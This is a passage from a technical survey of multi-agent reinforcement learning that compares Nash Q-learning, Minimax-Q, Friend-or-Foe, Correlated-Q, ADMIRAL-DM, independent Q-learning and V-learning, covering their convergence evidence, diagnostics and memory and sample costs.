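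Zehfroosh and Tanner's variant, Delayed Nash Q-learning, changes entries less often. All entries start at the highest possible value. After collecting $m$ targets for an entry, the learner lowers the entry only if it exceeds their average by a set margin. Small fluctuations therefore leave the stage game unchanged, which may reduce switching between equilibria.

With $\gamma = 0.8$ and $m = 50$, the algorithm reached an equilibrium in all 50 runs of each game. It took an average of 445,640 steps in the first game and 485,460 in the second. With 72 states and 16 joint actions, that is an average of about 400 visits to each state-action pair.

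At a true success rate of 79%, the chance of fifty successes in a row is about 1 in 130,000. But Zehfroosh and Tanner took the 79% figure from the earlier article instead of rerunning the original method, so differences in the set-up could explain part of the gap.

Their theorem doesn't explain the result either. For two agents, it limits the number of steps on which they do much worse than in equilibrium to roughly $|S||A|^2/(\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8)$. But it assumes the same conditions as Hu and Wellman's, which these games violate. At these settings, it also requires tens of thousands of samples per attempted update instead of 50.

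### A tiny game and a large one

Prasad and colleagues tested Nash Q-learning on a game with a single state, which the agents play repeatedly with a discount factor of 0.8:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Row 3 with column 3 is a pure equilibrium worth 1 to each agent per round. In a second, mixed equilibrium, each agent picks its first or second action with equal probability and gets 0.5. In 100 runs of 10,000 rounds, Nash Q-learning reached the pure equilibrium 3 times and the mixed one twice. In the other 95 runs, it oscillated or settled on strategies that weren't an equilibrium.

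Each table here has only nine entries, so neither storage nor a lack of data explains the failures. Exact ties are a more likely cause. If agent 2 plays column 3, agent 1 gets 1 from every row, and if agent 1 plays row 3, agent 2 gets 1 from every column. A tiny error in either table can therefore eliminate the pure equilibrium. The state's long-run value then drops from 5 to 2.5, which changes the targets for every entry.

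Prasad and colleagues' larger test was a meeting game on a 30×30 grid. Two agents choose among up to five moves each, and their reward falls as the distance between them grows. The game has 810,000 states and about 20 million combinations of state and joint action. After about 50 million iterations, Nash Q-learning had brought the agents into an 8×8 area, but its strategy still hadn't stabilised. Prasad and colleagues' own method, which updates strategies directly, brought them into a 4×4 area in about 20 million iterations.

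Nash Q-learning took nearly 50 hours to complete 5 × 10⁷ iterations, or 3.6 milliseconds per iteration. The other method took 42 minutes. Prasad and colleagues attribute the difference to Nash Q-learning's need to solve a two-player game at every iteration.

The run averaged only about 2.5 visits per combination, compared with about 400 in the small grid games, so a faster solver wouldn't have fixed the accuracy. Both agents in the meeting game receive the same reward, so a conflict of interest can't explain why the strategy didn't settle.

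### Eight tasks and one finished

Adalat and colleagues tested tabular Nash Q-learning on eight tasks, alongside several neural network methods. Four tasks were versions of a pursuit game with two or three agents. The others were a coin-collecting game, an apple harvest with four agents, a race to claim territory, and Stag Hunt repeated 20 times per episode.

Nash Q-learning finished only Stag Hunt. On the other seven tasks it ran out of time after 96 hours, on one processor core with about 8 GB of memory. (The Stag Hunt runs used a different processor.)

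In Stag Hunt, both agents succeed if they hunt stag together twice in a row and then make matching choices for the rest of the episode. After about 500,000 training steps, they succeeded in essentially all of the 1,000 test episodes for each of five random seeds. They learned with a version of the method that reuses each observed step to update entries for other stages of progress towards the goal.

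The success is weak evidence that the method works in general-sum games. Both agents receive the same reward for success, so their interests are identical and the selector can always pick a joint action that is best for both. Games like this are one of the two easy classes Hu and Wellman's theorem already covers.

The timeouts are hard to interpret because the study doesn't separate solver time from the effect of large tables. Its selector compares all the equilibria the solver returns, and reusing each step multiplies the number of backups. The tables also have separate entries for every time step, position and stage of progress.

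The planned training was short for tables of this kind. The coin and territory tasks allowed 200,192 steps, or about 780 episodes at the maximum length of 256 steps. Each time step would have received about 780 visits, spread over all the positions and joint actions possible at that point. Even with an instant solver, many table entries would have had few visits or none.

### Is an equilibrium the right target?

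Shoham and colleagues doubted in 2003 that convergence to a Nash equilibrium is a sensible goal, partly because an equilibrium strategy gives an agent no guidance unless the others play their equilibrium strategies too. In the stage game solved by hand earlier, for example, agent 1's payoffs are 3 and 0 in row 1 and 0 and 1 in row 2. In equilibrium, agent 1 plays row 1 half the time and expects 0.75. If agent 2 always plays column 2 instead, agent 1 averages only 0.5. By playing row 1 a quarter of the time, agent 1 would average 0.75 whatever agent 2 did.

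Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, add that an agent's play also teaches the others. Their example is a repeated game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down always gives the row player a higher payoff, so the only equilibrium of a single round is Down and Left, where the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1. But if the row player keeps playing Up, the column player learns to play Right, and they get 3 and 2. A Nash Q-learner that solves the stage game at each step will miss this outcome.

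The example shows a weakness of equilibria without memory more than of Nash equilibrium in general. Suppose the column player plays Right until the row player first plays Down, and Left from then on, while the row player plays Up until someone deviates, and Down after that. With a discount factor of at least 0.5, neither player can gain by deviating, so these strategies form an equilibrium of the repeated game that produces the better outcome. A Nash Q-learner could represent them only if the state recorded past actions, which would enlarge the table.

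They also describe a rock-paper-scissors championship with 495 entrants, and note that the winners of such events never play the equilibrium strategy. That strategy can't lose on average, but it can't exploit a predictable opponent. They concede that equilibria are more useful when the stage game is simple and the players repeat it many times, and that approximate equilibria have helped programs play poker.

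Learning can lead agents to an equilibrium even if nobody computes one. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) proves that simple learners reach approximate Nash equilibria in two-agent zero-sum stochastic games and in identical-interest ones. This supports equilibrium as a prediction in those classes, but they are also the classes where equilibrium selection causes the fewest problems for Nash Q-learning.

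Another reply is to make a narrower claim for these algorithms. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) treats most update rules that require coordination and heavy computation as ways to compute an equilibrium, not as models of how self-interested agents learn. Prasad and colleagues similarly say their algorithm matters if one accepts equilibrium as a goal for stochastic games.

The right test therefore depends on the purpose of the run. Someone studying the equilibria of a simulated market needs strategies from which no firm gains by deviating, while someone building one agent to face unknown opponents needs to measure its reward against a range of them. Shoham and colleagues note that equilibrium analysis has no role when one designer controls every agent and wants the highest total reward, because the agents can't deviate.

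### Checks during a run

Changes in the table entries are the easiest quantity to log, but a falling learning rate makes them small whether or not the targets have settled. Suppose $\alpha = 1/k$ on the $k$th visit and the target keeps alternating between 0.9 and 1.8. The entry stays near 1.35, and by the thousandth visit each update moves it by less than 0.0005. The gap between target and entry, before it is multiplied by the learning rate, is still about 0.45, so it is a better quantity to log.

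This gap never disappears if the next state is random, because different next states have different values. Averaging it over many visits removes that noise but also hides regular alternation between two equilibria. A small gap also doesn't prove that the strategies are good. In the example with two selectors, both learners' entries settle completely, yet the agents earn nothing. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns more generally that reinforcement learning can converge to poor policies without any diagnostic sign.

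To detect switching between equilibria, the program can record the selected strategies and their values each time it solves a state's stage game. Jumps in the values matter more than changes in the strategies, because switching between equilibria with equal values does not change the targets. Late in a run, the program can also add random errors to a stage game's entries, about as large as their recent changes, and solve the game again. If the values jump, the selector is probably near a discontinuity.

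A run that never switches between equilibria may still depend on an arbitrary early choice. Repeating the run with other random seeds and starting values can reveal this, unless the selector's built-in preference leads every run to the same equilibrium. If each agent runs its own learner, the program should also compare their copies of the tables.

Visit counts show which Q-table entries have too little data to trust. The average count can be misleading, because agents that mostly play the current equilibrium visit a few joint actions very often and the rest rarely. Low counts matter most for the joint actions that one agent can reach by deviating alone from the equilibrium, since those entries determine whether the equilibrium holds.

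A Q-table entry can be inaccurate even after many updates. With $\alpha = 1/k$, it is the plain average of all its targets, including early ones based on poor estimates of later states. If the first 100 of 1,000 targets were each too high by 5 and the rest were correct on average, the entry is too high by 0.5.

### Checks on the finished strategies

A simple first test is to let the agents play their final strategies and compare what they earn with what their tables predict. This would expose the two learners whose tables predict 1.8 each but who earn 0. If the numbers match, the predictions are right for those strategies, but the strategies may not be an equilibrium, because one agent might still earn more by switching to a different one. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* compared learners on reward and regret as well as on convergence to a Nash equilibrium.

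The most direct test of equilibrium is to measure how much each agent could gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs fixed. With the others fixed, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. If the transition probabilities are known, dynamic programming gives the largest possible gain exactly. Otherwise, ordinary Q-learning can search for a better strategy with a table of only $|S||A|$ entries.

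A search that finds no gain may have been too short. Adalat and colleagues continued training each agent for a limited time against frozen opponents and added up the improvements. They aimed for gains below 0.05 in the probability of success, but in some tasks they estimated each gain from only 32 episodes. By their own calculation, the margin of error with two agents was then about 0.52, so a low total didn't establish that the strategies were stable. By the same formula, a margin of 0.05 requires about 3,500 episodes.

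Their Stag Hunt result is more secure. The test episodes show with 95% confidence that each agent's probability of success is above 0.953. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, neither agent could gain more than 0.047 from any deviation, even one the search missed.

Measuring gains from the starting state gives only weak evidence about states that the agents rarely reach, so the program should repeat the test from those states if they matter. The test also doesn't distinguish a good equilibrium from a bad one. In a single round of Stag Hunt, two agents that both hunt hare can't gain by deviating alone, although each would get 4 instead of 3 if they both hunted stag.

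## Cheaper update rules that keep the joint-action table

Much of Nash Q-learning's running time, and many of its convergence failures, come from how the backup computes $V_i(s')$, the equilibrium value of the next state. Several methods compute this value differently and leave the rest of the backup unchanged. They avoid the search for a Nash equilibrium, and some need fewer tables, but each still stores $|A|^n$ entries per state.

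### Minimax-Q

Littman's learner for two-player zero-sum games sets the value of the next state to the most that agent 1 can guarantee itself:

$$V_1(s') = \max_{\pi}\,\min_b\,\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q_1(s',a,b)$$

The linear program described earlier computes this value. With 5 actions per agent, it has 6 unknowns and 5 inequalities. A single table with $|S||A|^2$ entries is enough for both agents. Shoham and colleagues cite a proof by Littman and Szepesvári that the table converges to the correct values in every two-player zero-sum game, under the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates.

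Littman tested the rule on his soccer game, where each player can move in four directions or stand still. The game has 760 states, each defined by the players' positions and who has the ball. A minimax-Q table therefore has 19,000 entries, compared with 3,800 for an ordinary Q-learner.

He trained two policies with each method for a million steps, one against a random opponent and one against another learner of the same kind. He then tested all four against a random player, a hand-built player with simple rules for scoring and blocking, and a challenger. To create the challenger, he froze the policy and trained a Q-learner to beat it. The table gives the share of completed games that each policy won:

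| Policy | Against random | Against hand-built | Against challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against its own kind | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, trained against random | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, trained against its own kind | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

The 76.3% was luck. Littman found that this policy happened to have a perfect defence against the hand-built player.

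An exact minimax strategy would break even against any opponent, so the minimax-Q policies hadn't converged. A million steps gives each table entry only about 53 visits on average. The learning-rate schedule may also have hurt. Littman used a single rate for the whole table and lowered it from 1 to 0.01 over the run, so an entry first updated near the end moved only about 1% of the way to its target.

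Minimax play is safe, but it wins more slowly against weak opponents. In 100,000 steps against the random player, the Q-learning policy trained for that opponent completed 11,300 games, while the corresponding minimax-Q policy completed 6,500. Both won over 99% of their games, so the Q-learner won about 1.7 times as many. Rawat describes this as a general weakness of the method, which plays the equilibrium strategy even when the opponent is exploitable. Littman counters that an opponent can trick an agent that keeps adapting into learning a poor policy and then exploit that policy.

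Littman suggested that the algorithm could reduce the computation needed to solve a linear program at every step by accepting approximate solutions or by using iterative methods, since a state's linear program changes slowly. If the players take turns, as in checkers or backgammon, no linear program is needed because a state's value is the maximum or minimum over the moves of the player whose turn it is.

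### Friend-or-Foe Q-learning

At a global optimum or a saddle point, the two cases in Hu and Wellman's convergence theorem, an agent can compute its value from its own table alone. Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, turned this observation into one update rule for each case:

$$\text{Friend:}\quad V_i(s') = \max_{\vec a}\,Q_i(s',\vec a)$$

$$\text{Foe:}\quad V_i(s') = \max_{\pi_i}\,\min_{a_{-i}}\,\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i)\,Q_i(s',a_i,a_{-i})$$

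The user has to tell the learner which rule to apply. The foe rule is minimax-Q when there are two agents. When there are more, it treats all the other agents as a single opponent that chooses their joint action.

Each learner keeps only its own table, which removes the factor $n$ from the storage. With ten agents in the running example, this reduces memory from 781 GB to 78 GB. The learner must still observe everyone's actions, because the table covers joint actions, but not their rewards. Firms that can observe their rivals' prices but not their profits could therefore use either rule.

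#### Cost per update

With ten agents and five actions each, the foe rule's linear program still has only 6 unknowns but $5^9 = 1{,}953{,}125$ inequalities, one for each joint action of the other nine agents. Only a few of these determine the solution, but the solver has to check every inequality to find them, which means reading 9.8 million table entries (78 MB).

The friend rule takes a maximum over the same 9.8 million entries, but it can do so without scanning them all at each update. Each backup changes only one entry, so a program can keep each state's entries in a heap, a data structure with the largest entry always at the top, and update it with a few dozen comparisons. This avoids exponential time per update, but the heap takes extra memory and the table's size is still exponential in $n$.

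#### What the values mean

The friend and foe rules both converge in every general-sum stochastic game under the usual conditions, because neither can enlarge an error in the table. The friend rule is the same as ordinary Q-learning by one imaginary agent that controls everybody's actions, and the foe rule is the same as minimax-Q against one imaginary opponent.

The values they converge to may not be equilibrium values, though. Prasad and colleagues point out that Friend-or-Foe learning reaches Nash equilibria only in restricted settings. They also found that it failed to reach one in many runs of their three-by-three game, where Nash Q-learning failed in 95 of 100 runs.

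The friend rule shows how such a failure can happen. In that game, its value converges to 5 for each agent, which is correct for the pure equilibrium at row 3 and column 3. But each agent's table has five joint actions tied at 5, and only the pure equilibrium is among the five in both tables. An agent that keeps only its own table can't tell which of its five is also worth 5 to the other agent.

Even when neither rule finds an equilibrium, their two values bound an agent's payoff in any Nash equilibrium. The payoff is at least the foe value, because the agent could switch to the strategy that guarantees it, and at most the friend value, because no joint action gives the agent more. These bounds hold for the whole stochastic game as well as for a single stage game. Someone unsure whether to run Nash Q-learning could therefore train a friend table and a foe table on the same plays. If the two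 values at the starting state are close, every stationary equilibrium is worth about the same to that agent, and there is little reason to compute one.

### Correlated-Q learning

Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005), in *Correlated Q-Learning*, replace the Nash equilibrium with a correlated equilibrium (CE) of the stage game, in which a mediator recommends an action to each agent. If $\mu$ is the mediator's distribution over joint actions, the value of the next state is

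$$V_i(s') = \sum_{\vec a}\mu(\vec a)\,Q_i(s',\vec a)$$

The learner needs all $n$ tables, because $\mu$ has to satisfy every agent's incentives. It finds $\mu$ with a linear program that has one unknown probability for each joint action. For each agent and each recommended action, the program needs one incentive constraint per alternative action, or $n|A|(|A|-1)$ in total. With five actions per agent:

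| Agents | Unknown probabilities | Incentive constraints | Coefficients in the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 40 | 200 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 100 | 62,500 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 200 | 391 million |

Solving this program takes time polynomial in the size of the stage game, $n|A|^n$, which is itself exponential in $n$. Correlated-Q therefore helps most with two or three agents that have many actions, where the tables fit in memory and the equilibrium search is the bottleneck. With ten agents, the constraint coefficients alone take up 3.1 GB at 8 bytes each.

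The solution can be much smaller than the linear program. Some methods, such as the simplex method, return a corner of the feasible region, where the number of joint actions with positive probability is at most one more than the number of incentive constraints. For ten agents, that is at most 201 of the 9.8 million joint actions, so the final strategy takes little space to store even though computing it requires the full table.

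#### Choosing among correlated equilibria

A stage game usually has many CEs, so the learner needs a selector. Greenwald and colleagues proposed four:

- The utilitarian rule maximises the agents' total payoff.
- The egalitarian rule maximises the lowest payoff.
- The republican rule maximises the highest payoff.
- The libertarian rule has each agent choose the CE that is best for itself.

The first two rules require solving a single linear program. The republican rule requires solving one for each agent and keeping the solution with the highest payoff. Under the libertarian rule, each agent solves its own linear program.

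Under the libertarian rule, learners with the same tables can compute different values for the same state, like the two learners with different selectors described earlier. The other rules avoid this only if the learners also break ties in the same way.

#### Evidence and objections

Greenwald and colleagues report that Correlated-Q learned CE policies on a standard test bed of small stochastic games, including grid games. In the early experiments that Shoham and colleagues reviewed, the agents converged to uncorrelated equilibria, which are ordinary Nash equilibria. In those games, Correlated-Q was easier to compute than Nash Q-learning but did not lead to a better outcome.

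Greenwald and colleagues proved that certain variants converge to stationary correlated equilibria in zero-sum and common-interest games. In a two-player zero-sum game, every correlated equilibrium has the same value, so the update is the same as in minimax-Q. When all agents have the same payoffs, the utilitarian rule picks the largest entry, as the friend rule does.

Outside these classes, Correlated-Q can fail where Nash Q-learning does. In the turn-taking games where every method based only on Q-values fails, only one agent chooses an action in each state, so a mediator has nothing to coordinate. The Q-tables still don't contain the probabilities needed for an equilibrium.

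Shoham and colleagues object that there is no reason to expect the signal in a computed CE to be available to the agents when they play after training. Agents that run the same program could share a random seed and each draw the same joint action from $\mu$, but then each would also see the others' recommendations, which can destroy the equilibrium. In the CE of Chicken described earlier, an agent told to yield complies because the other might dare. If it could see that the other had also been told to yield, it would dare. Such an equilibrium needs a mediator that keeps the recommendations private.

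### ADMIRAL-DM

ADMIRAL-DM, the decision-making algorithm of Subramanian and colleagues, doesn't solve for any kind of equilibrium. Its backup uses a single predicted joint action $\vec a'$ for the next state:

$$Q_i(s,\vec a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,\vec a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r_i + \gamma\,Q_i(s',\vec a')\bigr]$$

The learner keeps a table for every agent and uses the tables to predict what the others will do at $s'$, assuming that each will take the action with the highest value given the actions the rest just took. The learner then follows an advisor's recommendation, acts at random or plays the best reply to its predictions. It follows the advisor and acts at random less often as training proceeds.

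A trial run can set the initial probability of following the advisor. Subramanian and colleagues measure where the advisor's total reward falls between that of a random advisor and the highest possible. If the advisor's total reward is 60, a random advisor's is 20 and the highest possible is 100, the initial probability is (60 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 0.5.

Anyone implementing the method should check the exploration step, because the text and the pseudocode disagree. In the text, the agent takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and an advised action with probability $\varepsilon'$. In the printed pseudocode, it takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon - \varepsilon'$, or never if $\varepsilon'$ is larger than $\varepsilon$.

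#### The complexity comparison

Subramanian and colleagues say that ADMIRAL-DM stores $n|S||A|^n$ entries, the same as Nash Q-learning. They give the same formula for its running time, reasoning that in the worst case the learner has to query every table entry before an update. They conclude that ADMIRAL-DM is faster than Nash Q-learning.

The conclusion is right, but the formula greatly overstates the computation an update needs. With ten agents and 1,000 states, it gives 98 billion reads. An update takes about 70 reads and 10 writes, whatever the number of states. To predict one agent's greedy action, the program holds the other agents' actions fixed and compares five entries, which takes 50 reads for all ten agents. The backup then reads one old entry and one next-state entry from each of the ten tables and writes one new entry to each. A Nash Q-learner would read 98 million entries just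 to form the stage game.

The formula is closer to the time needed to update every table entry once. That takes $|S||A|^n$ updates with roughly $n|A|$ reads each, for a total of $|A|$ times the stated figure. ADMIRAL-DM removes the exponential factor from the time per update but not from the memory or the number of plays. Advice may direct the learner to useful joint actions sooner, but the learner must still visit all of them to build an accurate table.

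#### What the guarantee assumes

Subramanian and colleagues state a theorem that the tables converge to the Nash Q-values. The theorem requires the usual conditions on learning rates and repeated visits, and the agents must become greedy in the limit while continuing to explore. It also holds without an advisor.

The remaining assumption is that the Nash equilibrium of every stage game is a global optimum or a saddle point. Subramanian and colleagues call this weaker than Hu and Wellman's condition because the learner doesn't have to compute the equilibrium and use it in the update. Skipping that step simplifies the algorithm but hardly widens the class of games it covers. As written, the assumption also allows a global optimum in one stage game and a saddle point in another. Bowling showed that the backup may then enlarge errors, and Subramanian and colleagues describe this objection themselves.

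Mixed saddle points cause a further problem, because the proof assumes that greedy agents obtain the equilibrium value, but the algorithm's greedy agents reply to single predicted actions. In the earlier zero-sum game, agent 1's payoffs are 3 and 0 in row 1 and 0 and 1 in row 2, and the equilibrium is worth 0.75 to agent 1. If agent 1 predicts column 1, its best reply earns 3, and if it predicts column 2, its best reply earns 1. A target based on either reply is too high, and more training doesn't correct it.

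Subramanian and colleagues report that the tables still converged in practice when the assumption failed, but this doesn't prove that the strategies form an equilibrium.

### The same stage game under each rule

The earlier stage game with two good equilibria shows how much the values can differ. It pays 2 and 1 at row 1 and column 1, 1 and 2 at row 2 and column 2, and nothing elsewhere. The last column of the table gives what the agents earn if both play the strategies that the rule computes:

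| Rule | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 | Actual payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, row 1 and column 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Nash, row 2 and column 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Nash, mixed | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 each |
| Friend | 2 | 2 | 0 each |
| Foe | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 each |
| Egalitarian Correlated-Q | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 each |

The agents can't both get their friend values, because no cell gives them both 2. Agent 1 plays row 1, agent 2 plays column 2, and both get nothing, as with the two mismatched selectors earlier.

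The foe rule gives the same values as the mixed Nash equilibrium but different strategies. Agent 1 plays row 1 with probability 1/3, and agent 2 plays column 1 with probability 2/3. Agent 1 could then raise its payoff from 2/3 to 4/3 by always playing row 1, so these strategies aren't an equilibrium. The foe value is a guaranteed minimum, and a learner that relies on it may avoid a state where coordination would give a higher payoff.

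The egalitarian rule gives each of the two good cells probability one half. Each cell is an equilibrium by itself, so the agents can use a coin toss that both can see instead of a private mediator. If they tossed separate coins, they would match only half the time and average 0.75 each.

The egalitarian rule is also the most stable of the four Correlated-Q selectors in this game. An error of 0.01 in the table changes its values by at most 0.01. Every mixture of the two good cells has a total payoff of 3, so the utilitarian rule leaves agent 1's value anywhere between 1 and 2. The two pure equilibria tie under the republican rule, and under the libertarian rule each agent picks its own favourite. The egalitarian rule isn't stable in every game. It can't prevent the jump from 10 to 0 in the earlier example where only agent 2 has a choice, because each version of that game has just one equilibrium.

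ADMIRAL-DM has no fixed value for this game, because its predictions depend on the actions the agents took in the previous state. After row 1 and column 1, each agent expects the other to repeat its action, and the backup uses 2 and 1. After row 2 and column 2, the backup uses 1 and 2. After row 1 and column 2, agent 1 expects column 1 and plays row 1, while agent 2 expects row 2 and plays column 2, so they fail to coordinate again.

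## Learning without a joint-action table

All the update rules in the previous section need $|A|^n$ entries per state. Independent Q-learning needs only $|S||A|$ entries per agent. In the running example, ten agents store 50,000 entries in total, or 400 KB, compared with 781 GB for a single Nash Q-learner. The drawback of independent learning is the moving target described in the background section.

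### What independent Q-learners can reach

Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners with joint-action learners, which store a value for each joint action. A joint-action learner also counts how often the other agent has chosen each action, and uses those frequencies to average its table entries. In one of their games, both agents receive the same reward:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
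|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

While both agents explore at random, row 3 has the best average payoff for agent 1 (3.7) and column 3 has the best for agent 2 (1.7), so they first settle on that pair, which pays 5. As long as agent 1 stays with row 3, agent 2 can discover that column 2 pays 6. Agent 1 then finds that row 2 pays 7. Neither agent can improve on 7 by moving alone, so they stay there and don't reach the joint action that pays 11.

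The joint-action table doesn't prevent this. When a joint-action learner averages the table's entries over the other agent's past play, it gets roughly the values that an independent learner stores directly. The joint-action learner can also be slow to adapt when the other agent changes its behavior, because a long record of old play outweighs the recent play.

The extra information helps only if the learner uses it to explore. In another game, the agents get 10 for either of two good matches, 2 for a safe match, and a penalty if they aim for different good matches. With a penalty of 10, ordinary exploration sometimes ended at the safe match. In Claus and Boutilier's preliminary experiments, joint-action learners reached a good match every time when they also gave each action credit for the best reward it could lead to. An independent learner has no entry for that reward, so it can't explore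 this way.

Claus and Boutilier argue informally that both kinds of learner end up at a pure equilibrium in repeated games with a common reward, provided exploration gradually stops. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2021) prove a bound on the number of plays for a larger class of games in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games*. They analyse an algorithm by Arslan and Yüksel in which all agents hold their policies fixed for long phases. During a phase, each agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so its Q-values have a fixed target. At the end of the phase, an agent whose policy no longer looks best either switches or, with some probability, keeps the old one, which prevents the agents from all switching back and forth together.

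The guarantee covers weakly acyclic games, in which some sequence of best replies leads to an equilibrium from any starting point. These include games with a common reward but not rock-paper-scissors, where the best replies cycle. For two-player zero-sum games, Gao and colleagues cite a different decentralised Q-learning method, which converges in the limit. No such guarantee covers all general-sum games.

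### V-learning

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which agents learn state values instead of Q-values. For each state and time step, an agent stores one value, a visit count and a probability for each of its own actions. With $|A| = 5$, that is 7 numbers. For 1,000 states and 10 steps, ten agents store 700,000 numbers, or 5.6 MB, plus some working memory for the rule that updates the probabilities.

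That rule is an adversarial bandit algorithm. In each round, the learner picks one of $|A|$ actions and sees only that action's loss. "Adversarial" means that the losses may change arbitrarily between rounds, even in response to the learner's earlier actions. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. Good algorithms keep regret to about $\sqrt{|A|t}$ after $t$ rounds, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero.

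A common algorithm of this kind gives each action a weight $w(a)$ and plays it with probability $\pi(a)$, its share of the total weight. After action $a$ incurs a loss $\ell$ between 0 and 1, only that action's weight changes:

$$w(a) \leftarrow w(a)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\eta\,\ell}{\pi(a)+\eta}\right)$$

Suppose there are two equally likely actions, $\eta = 0.1$ and the loss is 0.6. The exponent is −0.1, so the chosen action's weight falls by about 10% and its probability drops from 0.5 to 0.475. Dividing by $\pi(a)$ compensates for the learner seeing the losses of rare actions less often.

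A V-learner runs a separate bandit for every state and step. On the $t$th visit to state $s$ at step $h$, each agent does the following:

1. Draw an action from the current probabilities for $s$ and $h$, then observe its own reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. Update the value: $V_h(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)V_h(s) + \alpha_t\,[r + V_{h+1}(s') + \beta_t]$. Wherever the value is used, cap it at $H+1-h$, the most the agent could still earn.
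3. Give the bandit for $s$ and $h$ the loss $(H - r - V_{h+1}(s'))/H$, and let it update the probabilities.

The bonus $\beta_t$ is proportional to $\sqrt{H^3|A|/t}$ and keeps the values of rarely visited states high, so that the agents explore them. The learning rate $\alpha_t = (H+1)/(H+t)$ gives older targets less weight than the plain average $\alpha = 1/k$ does. With $H = 10$, the first 100 of 1,000 targets have a combined weight of less than one in a billion, compared with a tenth under the plain average.

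The target contains no maximum and no equilibrium value, so the agent doesn't have to solve a stage game. It needs to see the full state, but not the other agents' actions or rewards. With five actions, each agent's update takes a few dozen operations, however many other agents there are.

### Why the number of joint actions drops out

The bandit's guarantee holds for any sequence of losses, so it applies even as the other agents learn and $V_{h+1}$ changes. The guarantee for Q-learning, by contrast, requires the other agents to keep their policies fixed.

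Low regret also leads to an equilibrium. In a single state, agents have low regret if, after many rounds, none of them could have done noticeably better by playing one fixed action throughout. A mediator that picks one of those rounds at random and has everyone play that round's strategies then produces an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), because a CCE requires that no agent can gain by committing to a fixed action instead.

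Each visit to a state gives every agent one round in its own bandit. The number of visits required therefore grows with $|A|$ (or with the largest action set if the sizes differ), and not with the number of joint actions. Jin and colleagues prove that V-learning needs about

$$\frac{H^5|S||A|}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{episodes for a CCE}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{H^5|S||A|^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{for a correlated equilibrium (CE).}$$

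The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of agents. It is larger for a CE because no agent may gain by replacing one recommended action with another, so each bandit has to keep its swap regret low, which is a stronger requirement. Song, Mei and Bai (2022), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, do this with one sub-learner for each action. They obtain the same bound for a CCE, and one with $H^6$ instead of $H^5$ for a CE.

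With 10 steps and $\varepsilon = 1$, V-learning's formulas give 500 million episodes for a CCE and 2.5 billion for a CE, whether there are two agents or ten. The first term of the joint-action bound by Li and colleagues is 25 million episodes for two agents and 9.8 trillion for ten. On that term alone, V-learning needs fewer episodes from four agents upward. But at $\varepsilon = 1$ the bound's second term is a thousand times larger than the first, so V-learning needs fewer episodes even with two agents.

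Li and colleagues' discussion of related work would lead a reader to a different conclusion, because it gives Song and colleagues' bound with the product of all the agents' action counts, while the original bound has the largest count. For ten agents with five actions each, the two differ by a factor of about 2 million. Their comparison table has the right dependence on actions for V-learning, but it lists $H^6$ because they count single plays instead of episodes.

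### Playing what V-learning has learned

V-learning's guarantee, like that of optimistic Nash Q-learning, is for a mixture of past policies. The action probabilities the agents hold at the end of training needn't form an equilibrium. To play the mixture, the agents start from a random training episode and jump to earlier ones. In V-learning, they jump before every action, regardless of the last joint action. They pick one of the earlier visits to the current state at the same step, using the weights that the learning rate gave those visits in the value update, and each agent plays the probabilities it held at that visit.

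The reconstructed policy jumps back in time because $V_h(s)$ is a weighted average of targets from past visits, and each target contains the next state's value as estimated at that visit. Apart from the bonuses, the policy's average return matches the estimated value. Replaying whole episodes wouldn't be enough. Golowich (2023), in *Computation and Learning of Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, notes that V-learning's policies, taken episode by episode, don't guarantee each agent low regret in the game as a whole. He cites a proof that no efficient algorithm can produce a sequence of independent policies with that guarantee unless efficient randomised algorithms exist for all PPAD problems.

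All agents must pick the same episodes and visits, so Jin and colleagues give them a shared random seed before play begins. The resulting policy is correlated, and it depends on the states visited earlier, because those determine which episodes the agents can jump to.

A CCE rules out gains only for an agent that commits to a strategy without using the seed. An agent that used the seed and had a record of the others' past policies could work out which strategies they were about to play and respond accordingly. The guarantee therefore holds only if the agents are willing to ignore this information or a mediator keeps the seed private.

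#### Memory

Memory use is constant during training, but the record grows with every play. For two players with action sets $A$ and $B$, Li and colleagues give its size as $|S|(|A|+|B|)T$ numbers, where $T$ is the number of plays. In the running example, the record takes 800 GB for a million episodes of 10 steps. That is less than the 2 TB optimistic Nash Q-learning needs, but far more than the 2 MB given by the formula for ME-Nash-QL.

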